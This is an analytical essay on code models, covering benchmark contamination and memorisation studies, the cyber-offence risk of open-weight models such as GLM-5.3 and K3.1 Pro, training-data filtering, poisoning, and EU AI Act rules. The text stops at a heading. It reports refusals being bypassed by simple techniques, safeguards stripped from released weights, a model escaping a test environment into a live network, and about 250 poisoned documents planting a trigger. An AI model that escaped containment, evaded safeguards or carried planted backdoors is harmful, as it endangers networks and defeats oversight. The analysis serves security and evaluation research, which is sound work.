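Coding benchmarks are prone to contamination because their makers often take tasks from public repositories and programming websites, which model developers also use for training. An answer can reach the training data through a copy of a repository or a student's folder of solved exercises. A model trained on that data may then pass the test without being able to solve similar problems.

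In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched StarCoder's training data for 83 software-engineering benchmarks in Python, Java and C/C++. They used MinHash, the method BigCode had used to find near-duplicates, to reduce 1.7 trillion possible pairs to about 6,700. Two people then read each remaining pair, and the team confirmed 1,950 as duplicates, so about seven in ten automatic matches were false alarms. The search could also have missed heavily rewritten answers.

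On average, the training data contained 4.8% of a Python benchmark, 2.8% of a Java one and 0.7% of a C/C++ one. But the averages hide large differences:

| Benchmark | Task | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, code generation | Writing programs | 0 of 511 |
| HumanEval, the Codex problems | Writing functions | 3 of 164 (1.8%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
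| BigCloneBench | Recognising copied code | 508 of 912 (55.7%) |
| QuixBugs | Repairing one faulty line | 40 of 40 (100%) |

BigCode removed copies of popular benchmarks such as HumanEval from its training data but missed a repository called "PatrickShaw/QuixBugs", which was a copy of the whole QuixBugs benchmark. QuixBugs scores are therefore suspect for StarCoder and for every model built on it. Searching the repositories for benchmark names would have caught this.

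Zhou and colleagues also tried to measure how much leaks raise scores. On APPS, a collection of programming exercises, a 7-billion-parameter StarCoder solved 4.4% of leaked problems on the first try and 0.9% of the others. The ratio is 4.9, but it is based on very few problems. The published percentages are consistent with the model solving 6 of 45 leaked problems, or 12 of 90, in three tries. Popular exercises may also be easier and more widely copied, so leaks may not explain the whole gap. The study's 10.8% leak rate for APPS is doubtful too, because 108 leaked problems out of the 10,000 it lists would be about 1.1%.

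Few models allow a search like this. In the disclosure audit by Islam and Zaman, all 14 of the more open releases met the requirement on reproducing the training data, and none of the 27 open-weight releases did.

### Whether bugs in the training data come back out

Access to the data also lets researchers study how it affects the code a model writes. *Model See, Model Do?*, published in January 2026, examined whether models are more likely to reproduce a bug if it was in their training data. It used 16,899 single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with the programmer's fix.

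The team could run models of up to 20 billion parameters and preferred ones with open training data, but in October 2025 only two of the top 50 models on EvalPlus had open data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. The team therefore used the three sizes of StarCoder2, along with JetBrains's Mellum-4B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which were also trained on The Stack v2. Part of Mellum's training data is secret, so a bug missing from The Stack v2 could still have been in the data Mellum was trained on.

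Searching 68 terabytes of code for every bug and fix would be slow, so the team used a Data Portrait, a 90-gigabyte index of the dataset based on a Bloom filter. To build the index, the code was split into consecutive 50-character pieces, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Each piece was run through hash functions, and the resulting positions were marked in a large table. To look up a snippet, the tool hashes its pieces the same way and checks for the marks. The filter never misses a piece that is in the index, but it wrongly reports a match about 0.1% of the time.

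Because the index holds only one piece in every 50 characters, a snippet needs at least

50 + 50 − 1 = 99 characters

to be certain of containing a complete indexed piece. The team padded shorter statements with the code on both sides. This creates a weakness, because a matching piece may cover only about half of the statement. If the bug and the fix differ in the other half, the tool will report both as present even if the dataset contains only one.

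Next, the team gave each model the code before the faulty line and calculated the probability of every token in the bug and in the fix. There are several ways to turn those numbers into one score. Perplexity is a common one:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each. A lower value means the model finds the line more predictable. The table shows how often StarCoder2-7B scored the fix better than the bug by three measures.

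| In The Stack v2 | Pairs | By perplexity | By average token probability | By lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 2,335 (14%) | 62% | 60% | 68% |
| Neither | 11,286 (67%) | 57% | 54% | 76% |
| Both | 2,169 (13%) | 51% | 49% | 73% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 (7%) | 44% | 38% | 78% |

Perplexity favoured the fix in most pairs when only the fix was in the training data, and the bug in most pairs when only the bug was. The lowest token probability favoured the fix in every group, which the paper takes as a sign that models learn something about correctness beyond copying. But this measure favoured the fix most when the data contained only the bug. Exposure can't easily explain that, so the groups probably differ in other ways. For example, bugs in the bug-only group had lasted an average of 14,152 commits before someone fixed them, compared with 6,373 in the fix-only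 group. A firmer test would train two models, one on data with the bugs and one on data without them.

The team also had each model complete the code five times and looked for exact copies of the bug or the fix. The models wrote the bug much more often than the fix in every group, and most often when the data contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the data helped very little. These counts make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because a correct repair with a different variable name matches neither version. The test also uses only places where a programmer had made a mistake, so the preceding code may make that mistake more likely.

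One claim about Mellum looks like an error. The paper reports that Mellum still favoured fixes by perplexity (58%) when only the bug was in the data. But perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the two measures must always pick the same line. The paper gives 47% for the geometric mean, which would mean that Mellum shifted towards the bug, as StarCoder2 did.

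### Memorised repairs in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. An agent receives a real bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. The original fixes are public, so any developer that trains on GitHub code may have included them in its training data.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, having published it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash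 reproduced the bug report and the repair, including the line numbers, when given only a task's identifier.

API access was enough to question the models, but OpenAI's first clue came from GPT-5.2's private reasoning, which customers don't get. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report never mentioned, and the reasoning showed that GPT-5.2 remembered it from a later version of the software.

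These examples prove that the models learned some of the answers but don't show how much this raised their scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the increase by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. They translated each agent's commands back to the original names, so the underlying task stayed the same.

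| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's larger fall isn't comparable with the others, because its 300 tasks were the ones with the strongest signs of leakage. Among the individual changes, renaming had the largest effect on the other three models.

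A disguise can also make a task harder, since a new name may describe the code badly. Chen, Yang and colleagues give the example of renaming "QuerySet", a good name for a set of database queries, to "LedgerSuite". They tested for this effect with 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise does little harm when a model can't have memorised the answer. But 17.27% is only 19 tasks, and if the score had fallen by the same proportion as on the old benchmark, the model would have solved only four or five fewer.

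Even if disguising the code does no harm in itself, the drops in the models' scores don't measure cheating. A programmer who knew one of these projects well would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it. Some of what the models lost was knowledge that would help them with new bugs in the same project.

### Why indirect tests are weak evidence

When the training data is secret, outsiders have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. A long, exact recitation is good evidence that the model was trained on the text. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents build whole programs from specifications, then measured what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original project. Claude Fable 5 went above 50% on 30 tasks and reached 98% on one, a match that independent work is unlikely to produce. Eight other models never passed 50%.

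Weaker matches are much harder to interpret, because a model can reach the same answer through skill. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models identified the relevant file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark. Most of the 76% therefore need not come from memorised tasks.

A failure to match is even less informative. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions with the original ones and found them too different to be copies, but it acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model could have learned the idea behind a repair without being able to repeat its text.

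Zhou and colleagues found that a model's probabilities did not reliably show which benchmark samples were in its training data. They took 1,300 samples, half of which they knew had leaked to StarCoder, and ranked them by perplexity. Since a model should find text from its training data more predictable, they guessed that the most predictable samples had leaked. In most cases, 40% to 50% of these guesses were right, which is no better than chance. This test requires more information than most APIs provide, so even having the weights doesn't make up for not having the data.

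The best evidence on the other side comes from Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, whose method needs only a model's text output. It first checks whether the model knows a project. It finds unusual words that recur in the project but rarely appear elsewhere, gives the model the code before each one and counts exact completions. If a model that had never trained on the project would succeed with probability P₀, the chance of at least k successes in n attempts is

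p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

With P₀ = 0.1, six successes in 20 attempts would give p ≈ 0.011, which is fairly strong evidence that the project was in the data. Under this method, the task then counts as contaminated if the project's public history shows that the repair was still in the code shortly before the model's training cutoff.

Wu and colleagues' contamination test reached an AUC of about 0.9 on models with known training data, meaning that it would rank a contaminated task above a clean one about nine times in ten. However, they describe StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2 as trained on The Stack v2. This can be true only of StarCoder2, because the other two came out in May 2023, before BigCode released that dataset. The versions of The Stack overlap, so many of the contamination labels may still be right, but the result needs repeating with the correct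 data.

Wu and colleagues also removed suspect tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version. Success rates for the ten best entries fell by more than 20% of their original value on medium-difficulty tasks. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the remaining tasks included ones whose repairs programmers had later replaced, and those may be harder.

### Private tests, fresh tasks and supervised access

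*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* advises researchers to use open-weight models whenever they can and to justify any use of a closed one. It also suggests that reviewers reject papers that don't address the problems of closed models. A defender of closed models could reply that better tests would solve many of these problems without anyone publishing weights or data.

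Private tests are the most convincing part of that reply. A developer can't train on questions it has never received, and the private PortBench and FrontierCode tests showed larger gaps between models than public tests had. But outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, which are common in coding benchmarks. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but by October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) had repaired or retired 480 of that benchmark's 731 tasks. A private benchmark could have just as many faults, and they could go uncorrected for years.

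Anyone can inspect fresh tasks, and a model can't have trained on the fix for a bug that nobody had fixed when it was trained. But each new model needs a new batch of tasks, and each batch is small. The 110 tasks in the disguise experiment were enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* stops agents from looking up answers during a test, but its public repairs are older than the models it evaluates, so it can't rule out memorisation.

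Supervised access means a provider lets chosen evaluators do things ordinary customers can't, usually on its own computers and under agreed conditions. Limited forms already exist, such as CAISI's tests with some safeguards turned off and Mistral's early version of Large 4 for selected partners. A provider could go further and offer a frozen version, full token probabilities and a way to examine activations. That would remove most of the technical objections to closed models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* calls for exact versions, lasting access to old ones and assurances that both are genuine, and states that no known provider offers all of this.

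Supervised access could extend to training data without exposing it. A Data Portrait lets people check whether the data contains text they already have, but doesn't let them read anything else. A closed developer could publish one, or let an evaluator search it, and reveal little to competitors. Programmers could learn more by searching for their own code, so a company's lawyers might object. Evaluators would also need some assurance that the index covered all the training data, including post-training data. For now, outsiders mostly have to trust developers' own checks. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened several SWE-bench versions for signs of memorisation before releasing Opus 4.7 and left suspect problems out of its headline scores, but outsiders can't confirm that it found them all.

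Independence is the harder problem, because the provider decides who gets access and can end it. A critic of the provider may never get access, and other researchers can't repeat the work. This is a serious problem for studies like *Model See, Model Do?*, which needed both token probabilities and a searchable record of the training data. A closed provider would have to give the same evaluator both, then do so again for anyone who doubted the result. The problem matters little to a company that wants to know which model fixes more of its bugs, since it can test the models on its own private code.

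## How open weights change the risk of misuse

Someone who runs a downloaded model on private code doesn't have to tell anyone what they are looking for, and the model's developer can't see them doing it. This privacy is useful both to a company that wants to fix its own software and to a criminal who has got hold of another company's code.

### Losing control of a released model

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, close an attacker's account or withdraw the model, as the British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. People with the weights can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

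Releasing a model's weights is a permanent decision, and the developer has to make it before it knows everything the model can do. Better agent software or further training by outsiders can make the model more capable a year later. A closed provider can respond to such surprises when they happen.

Zhipu tried to reduce the risk from GLM-5.3 by delaying the weights. When it launched the model on 14 August 2026, it warned that it would hold the weights back for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu worked with vetted security partners during the delay, then published the weights under the MIT licence. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable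 hacking models, and this requirement has no end date. A two-week delay gives software makers time to fix flaws the model has already found, but it doesn't limit what people can do with the model afterwards.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each. An attacker could run it on a pair of linked workstations. K3.1 Pro is almost nine times as large, so most attackers would have to rent it from a hosting company. The company could notice what they were doing and cut them off, but they could then try a less careful host.

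Even before anyone modifies GLM-5.3, its refusals seem to offer little protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which produced the study, sells Claude and so has an interest in this comparison. But the non-profit SaferAI found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

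### Uses for defenders

The code that most needs a security review, such as a bank's payment system or a power station's control software, often can't be sent to an outside provider. An open-weight model can review it on the owner's machines. In a related argument for publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot says that open access helps teams check old code that rarely gets a security review.

Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some were about 40 years old. A discovery helps defenders only after someone confirms the flaw, fixes it and gets users to install the fix, and maintainers may not have time to handle an average of nine new reports per project.

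Defenders can do much of this with closed models too, but a provider's safeguards can't easily distinguish a security tester from an attacker, because both ask for a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw). Large companies can solve this by registering with the provider, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may not qualify or may not bother to apply.

### What counts as added risk

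Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't.

To estimate the marginal risk of open weights, an analyst names a specific threat, then works out what attackers can already do without open models and what existing defences stop. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the model adds and considers how easily defences could adapt. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in cybersecurity to be low. But no open-weight model that year could build the exploits that GLM-5.3 can, so the estimate needs redoing.

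Criminal groups that break into companies for ransom can already download scanners and published exploits for free, buy stolen passwords and rent ransomware. Old exploits often still work because many companies are slow to install security updates. Groups that attack these companies can work somewhat faster with an open model but don't need one. The model helps more with exploiting flaws that have no public exploit, since few criminals have the skill to write one.

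The group could also try a closed model. Official test scores for closed models overstate the help it would get, because the evaluators turned off some of the safeguards that criminals would face. An open-weight model that is six months behind could therefore still be the strongest model that will reliably help the group. But determined attackers sometimes get past the safeguards of closed models, so the open model adds less to the risk than its full ability suggests.

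Price also matters for attackers who want to try many targets. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek has since raised its prices, but V4-Pro would still be cheap at several times that price. However, it did not get as far as the other models.

Uren (2026), writing on the American law site Lawfare in June, suggested that if open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, there is little point in restricting closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered that model only to selected defenders. The British tests show that his conclusion was premature, because the best open-weight model at the time was level with closed models from the previous November and February, and Mythos Preview was far ahead of those.

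### Government tests

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested several open-weight models, separately and together. AISI tests models on 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill, and on simulated networks that require a long series of steps. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on one of those networks and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark.

| Model | Test | Result | Comparison |
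|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus came out 4 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus came out 5 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Step 11 of 32 on average | Level with Opus 4.5, from just under 7 months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | Simulated network | Step 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 for the best American models |
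| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 32% | 24% for GLM-5.2 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap in ability was larger than these scores suggest. Other benchmarks count crashing a program as a success, although taking control of it is much harder, so *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives credit for each stage in between. K3 earned all its credit from the earlier stages and never reached the last one, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41.

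K3 did better on the simulated network, which has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

The simulated network has no defenders and was built with a way through. The model starts inside it and isn't penalised for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network somebody might notice its first failure. The result therefore shows that K3 can attack small, badly defended networks on its own, but it is little evidence of how K3 would perform against well-defended ones.

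GLM-5.3 came out after these tests. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, found it to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, a private security company, gave the model 13 multi-stage attacks to attempt. It completed three at least once and failed the other ten every time, which was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

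### The six-to-seven-month lag

Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. To compare models that have taken different tests, Epoch AI gathered about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and combined the results into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores:

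| Model | Access | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, selected users | April | 165 |

GLM-5.3 falls between closed models from March and April, which were six to seven months old in October. Like Raschka's three months, this estimate counts up to the day of the comparison, so it is longer than the time between releases. Closed models first passed 160 in April, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, four to five months later. This fits AISI's range of four to seven months for earlier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

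The scores are rough. Epoch AI needs results from only two benchmarks to place a model on the scale, and Mantell and Stewart advise caution with scores that rest on a few tests. AISI says its method probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it didn't adjust its set-up to get their best performance.

Defenders can use the interval only if they have access to the better closed models. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Everyone who runs that software benefits if the repairs reach them. Companies with unusual or in-house software are left out unless they can look for the flaws themselves.

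A security fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, and a fix can appear there before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A head start of several months doesn't help defenders with such flaws, because the attacker works from the fix. Software makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. This is feasible for a browser that updates itself, but much harder for a factory machine or hospital scanner that someone has to update by hand.

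Closed models could presumably exploit the same gap if their safeguards allowed it, but using an open-weight model guarantees that no provider will interrupt the work.

### Documented attacks

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do when asked. There is less evidence about real attacks, and much of it involves closed models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransom. Later that year it reported a spying campaign that used Claude for most of the work. In both cases Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts.

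In 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that used an open-weight code model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, to generate commands for collecting information and documents from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware to a Russian state hacking group. Any competent programmer could have written those commands, so the model added little. The malware also accessed the model through Hugging Face's API, so the attackers gave up the main advantage of open weights and relied on a host that could have blocked them.

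Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by a consultancy that sells cyber defence, lists two newer incidents. In the first, known as the Hugging Face incident, a model broke out of a test environment and into another organisation's live network in July 2026. The breach was accidental, and nobody had asked the model to commit a crime. In the second, in mid-August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. The report doesn't connect either incident to an open-weight model.

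Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, looks at what happened after the release of GLM-5.3. Earlier in the autumn he had written that even an accidental release of Mythos's weights would have left the world "more or less fine", because GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had changed after a month. Since then, there had been a wave of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, which people called "Black October", and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert mostly stands by his view but is nervous about it. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use a Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker must first get people to visit a prepared website.

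The lack of documented attacks with GLM-5.3 is some evidence that the harm has so far been modest, but the evidence is limited because nobody is in a position to see such attacks. Anthropic knows about the crimes committed with Claude because it runs Claude. When someone uses a downloaded model, investigators have only the traces left on the victim's machines, and an exploit looks much the same whichever model wrote it. The public record will therefore overstate the share of attacks that involve closed models. It also can't show whether open models contributed to Black October, since defenders were using AI to look for flaws at the same time.

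### How Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

Moonshot AI noticed that its model got steadily better at exploiting software during post-training, although the company hadn't set out to train a hacking model. It traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

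Moonshot measured the effect with its own benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of its choice while the program's protections are on. Moonshot tested both the released K3.1 Pro and a version trained without the cuts. Constantin gives the scores of two other open-weight models on the same test.

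| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, before the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, which Moonshot had published three months earlier. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) fairly describes the company as having reduced its newest model's ability, though the model is still better at hacking than what Moonshot had already made public.

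Even the reduction may be smaller than it looks. All four percentages are consistent with a benchmark of 21 tasks, of which 19, 18, 17 and 7 were solved, though Moonshot may have used 42 tasks or another multiple of 21. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts, a difference that could easily be chance.

Moonshot's benchmark is also easier than ExploitBench. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but failed to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks that the British and American institutes set it. A score of 81% on Moonshot's benchmark therefore doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro can exploit four-fifths of new flaws. An outside evaluator could measure how much K3.1 Pro has improved on K3 by running both models on ExploitBench.

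Moonshot justifies the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, and the DeepSeek score supports it. K3.1 Pro would have been the strongest open-weight model in the table without the cuts, but it is now slightly weaker than DeepSeek's model, which attackers could already download. On 21 tasks, however, the difference would again be a single task.

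Every developer can follow this rule while the total risk keeps rising, because each release adds little to the one before and then becomes the baseline for the next. Closed models also make a poor baseline, because their providers can block attackers and Moonshot can't. A developer that took these problems seriously would also set an absolute limit, such as not publishing a model that can reliably complete a network attack without help.

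### How long a data filter lasts

Removing material from the training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse requests about it, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. If the model was trained without the material, that knowledge has to come from another source.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models performed much worse on that subject than unfiltered ones, but just as well on unrelated subjects. The effect survived up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, well over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. However, 300 million tokens is a tiny fraction of the trillions that developers use for pre-training,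 so the result shows that the filter can withstand a fairly small amount of retraining. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

There are two reasons to expect less from Moonshot's filter. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start, while Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3 and describes cuts only at the later stages, so the model presumably retains what K3 learned about security in pre-training. Hacking skills are also harder to separate from a model's other skills than knowledge of biological weapons is. A model needs particular facts to help with a pathogen, but most of the work of writing an exploit is ordinary programming: reading code, working out how memory behaves and running experiments until something works. This would explain why the model kept most of its ability after Moonshot removed the security data.

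K3 may have been an accidental experiment of the same kind. If distillation explains its weak exploit writing, as The Decoder suggests, then K3 missed advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters keep it out of Claude's answers. If so, the gap didn't last. By October, Moonshot's additional training had raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5%, or to 81.0% when the company tried to avoid an increase. A small criminal group couldn't afford training on that scale, but another AI company or a government could, and either could start from the published weights.

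### Risks from open training data

Published training data carries different risks from published weights. The data could expose secrets, or someone could tamper with it, but nobody can attack a network with a list of source files.

Passwords and access keys in a dataset like The Stack were already on public websites, where criminals routinely search for them. Publishing the dataset adds to the risk mainly when a programmer has since deleted the file, because copies of the dataset will keep it. Unlike released weights, a leaked key can be made harmless if its owner cancels and replaces it. The owner has to know about the leak first, which is another reason for developers to offer a public search page.

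Tampering, or poisoning, means planting material in training data to teach a model something harmful, such as inserting a security flaw whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. For comparison, 250 files would be about one in two million of StarCoder2's 528 million files in popular languages. Teaching a model to write subtly insecure code is harder than making it produce gibberish and might take more documents.

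An attacker can put poisoned code on GitHub whether or not a developer publishes its dataset. But if the dataset is published, the attacker can check whether the files got in, and can use the filtering code to work out which kinds of file would get through next time. If the dataset is published as a list of web addresses, an attacker who takes over an address can also change what later users download, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The Software Heritage identifiers in The Stack v2 prevent this, because a changed file would no longer match its identifier.

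Open training data helps most once somebody knows what to look for. A researcher could search a published dataset for a known malicious repository, much as Zhou and colleagues searched StarCoder's training data for benchmarks. Every developer that had trained on the dataset could then check whether its own model was affected. If the training data is secret, only the developer can search it. Searching is much less useful for finding a trigger phrase that nobody has discovered yet, because the files around it may look like normal code.

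## How laws and governments treat open releases

Moonshot chose its own limit on K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Governments are now deciding how much freedom developers should have to set such limits themselves. The European Union has passed laws with special rules for open releases, while the United States has so far relied mostly on voluntary measures.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the "provider", usually the developer that first makes the model available in the EU. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) count uploading weights to a public site as making a model available. The provider is whoever developed and uploaded the model, so Moonshot is responsible for K3, not Hugging Face, which hosts it.

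The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, which includes code, and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The smallest StarCoder2 model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Training it took about 5.9 × 10^22 operations, which is below the threshold. The largest took about 3.9 × 10^23, which is above it. But a model above the threshold still isn't general-purpose if it does only a narrow set of tasks well. The Commission's examples of narrow models include speech transcribers and chess programs but no code model, so it is unclear whether the larger StarCoder2 models count as general-purpose. Qwen and Kimi models also write prose and answer questions, so they fit the general-purpose category much more clearly.

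The law lifts some duties for models under a free and open-source licence, as the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out:

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
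| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | No | No | Yes |

The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open releases help research and innovation, and that a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright. The copyright policy and the training summary therefore remain compulsory, and the policy must include a way to find and respect authors' opt-outs.

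Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. These models lose the exemption that an open licence would otherwise give them, because publishing their weights may make them more transparent but doesn't make them less dangerous.

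The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which became applicable on 27 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Commission's updated text marks no changes in Article 53, so the exemption for open-source models appears to be intact.

### Which licences qualify

A qualifying licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require credit, or require anyone who redistributes the model to do so under the same terms. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, restrict use above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

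The developer also can't charge for the model indirectly. Making the model free for academic use but charging for commercial use counts as charging, and so does offering it only on the developer's own paid platform. Optional paid services are allowed, so Alibaba can sell API access to a model that people can also download for free.

This test is much easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition because it requires neither training data nor training code. It may also be more lenient about use restrictions, because the Commission accepts safety terms that are proportionate to a significant risk and don't discriminate between users. StarCoder2's ban on generating malware could well qualify, though its other use restrictions would have to meet the same conditions.

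### Two code models under the Act

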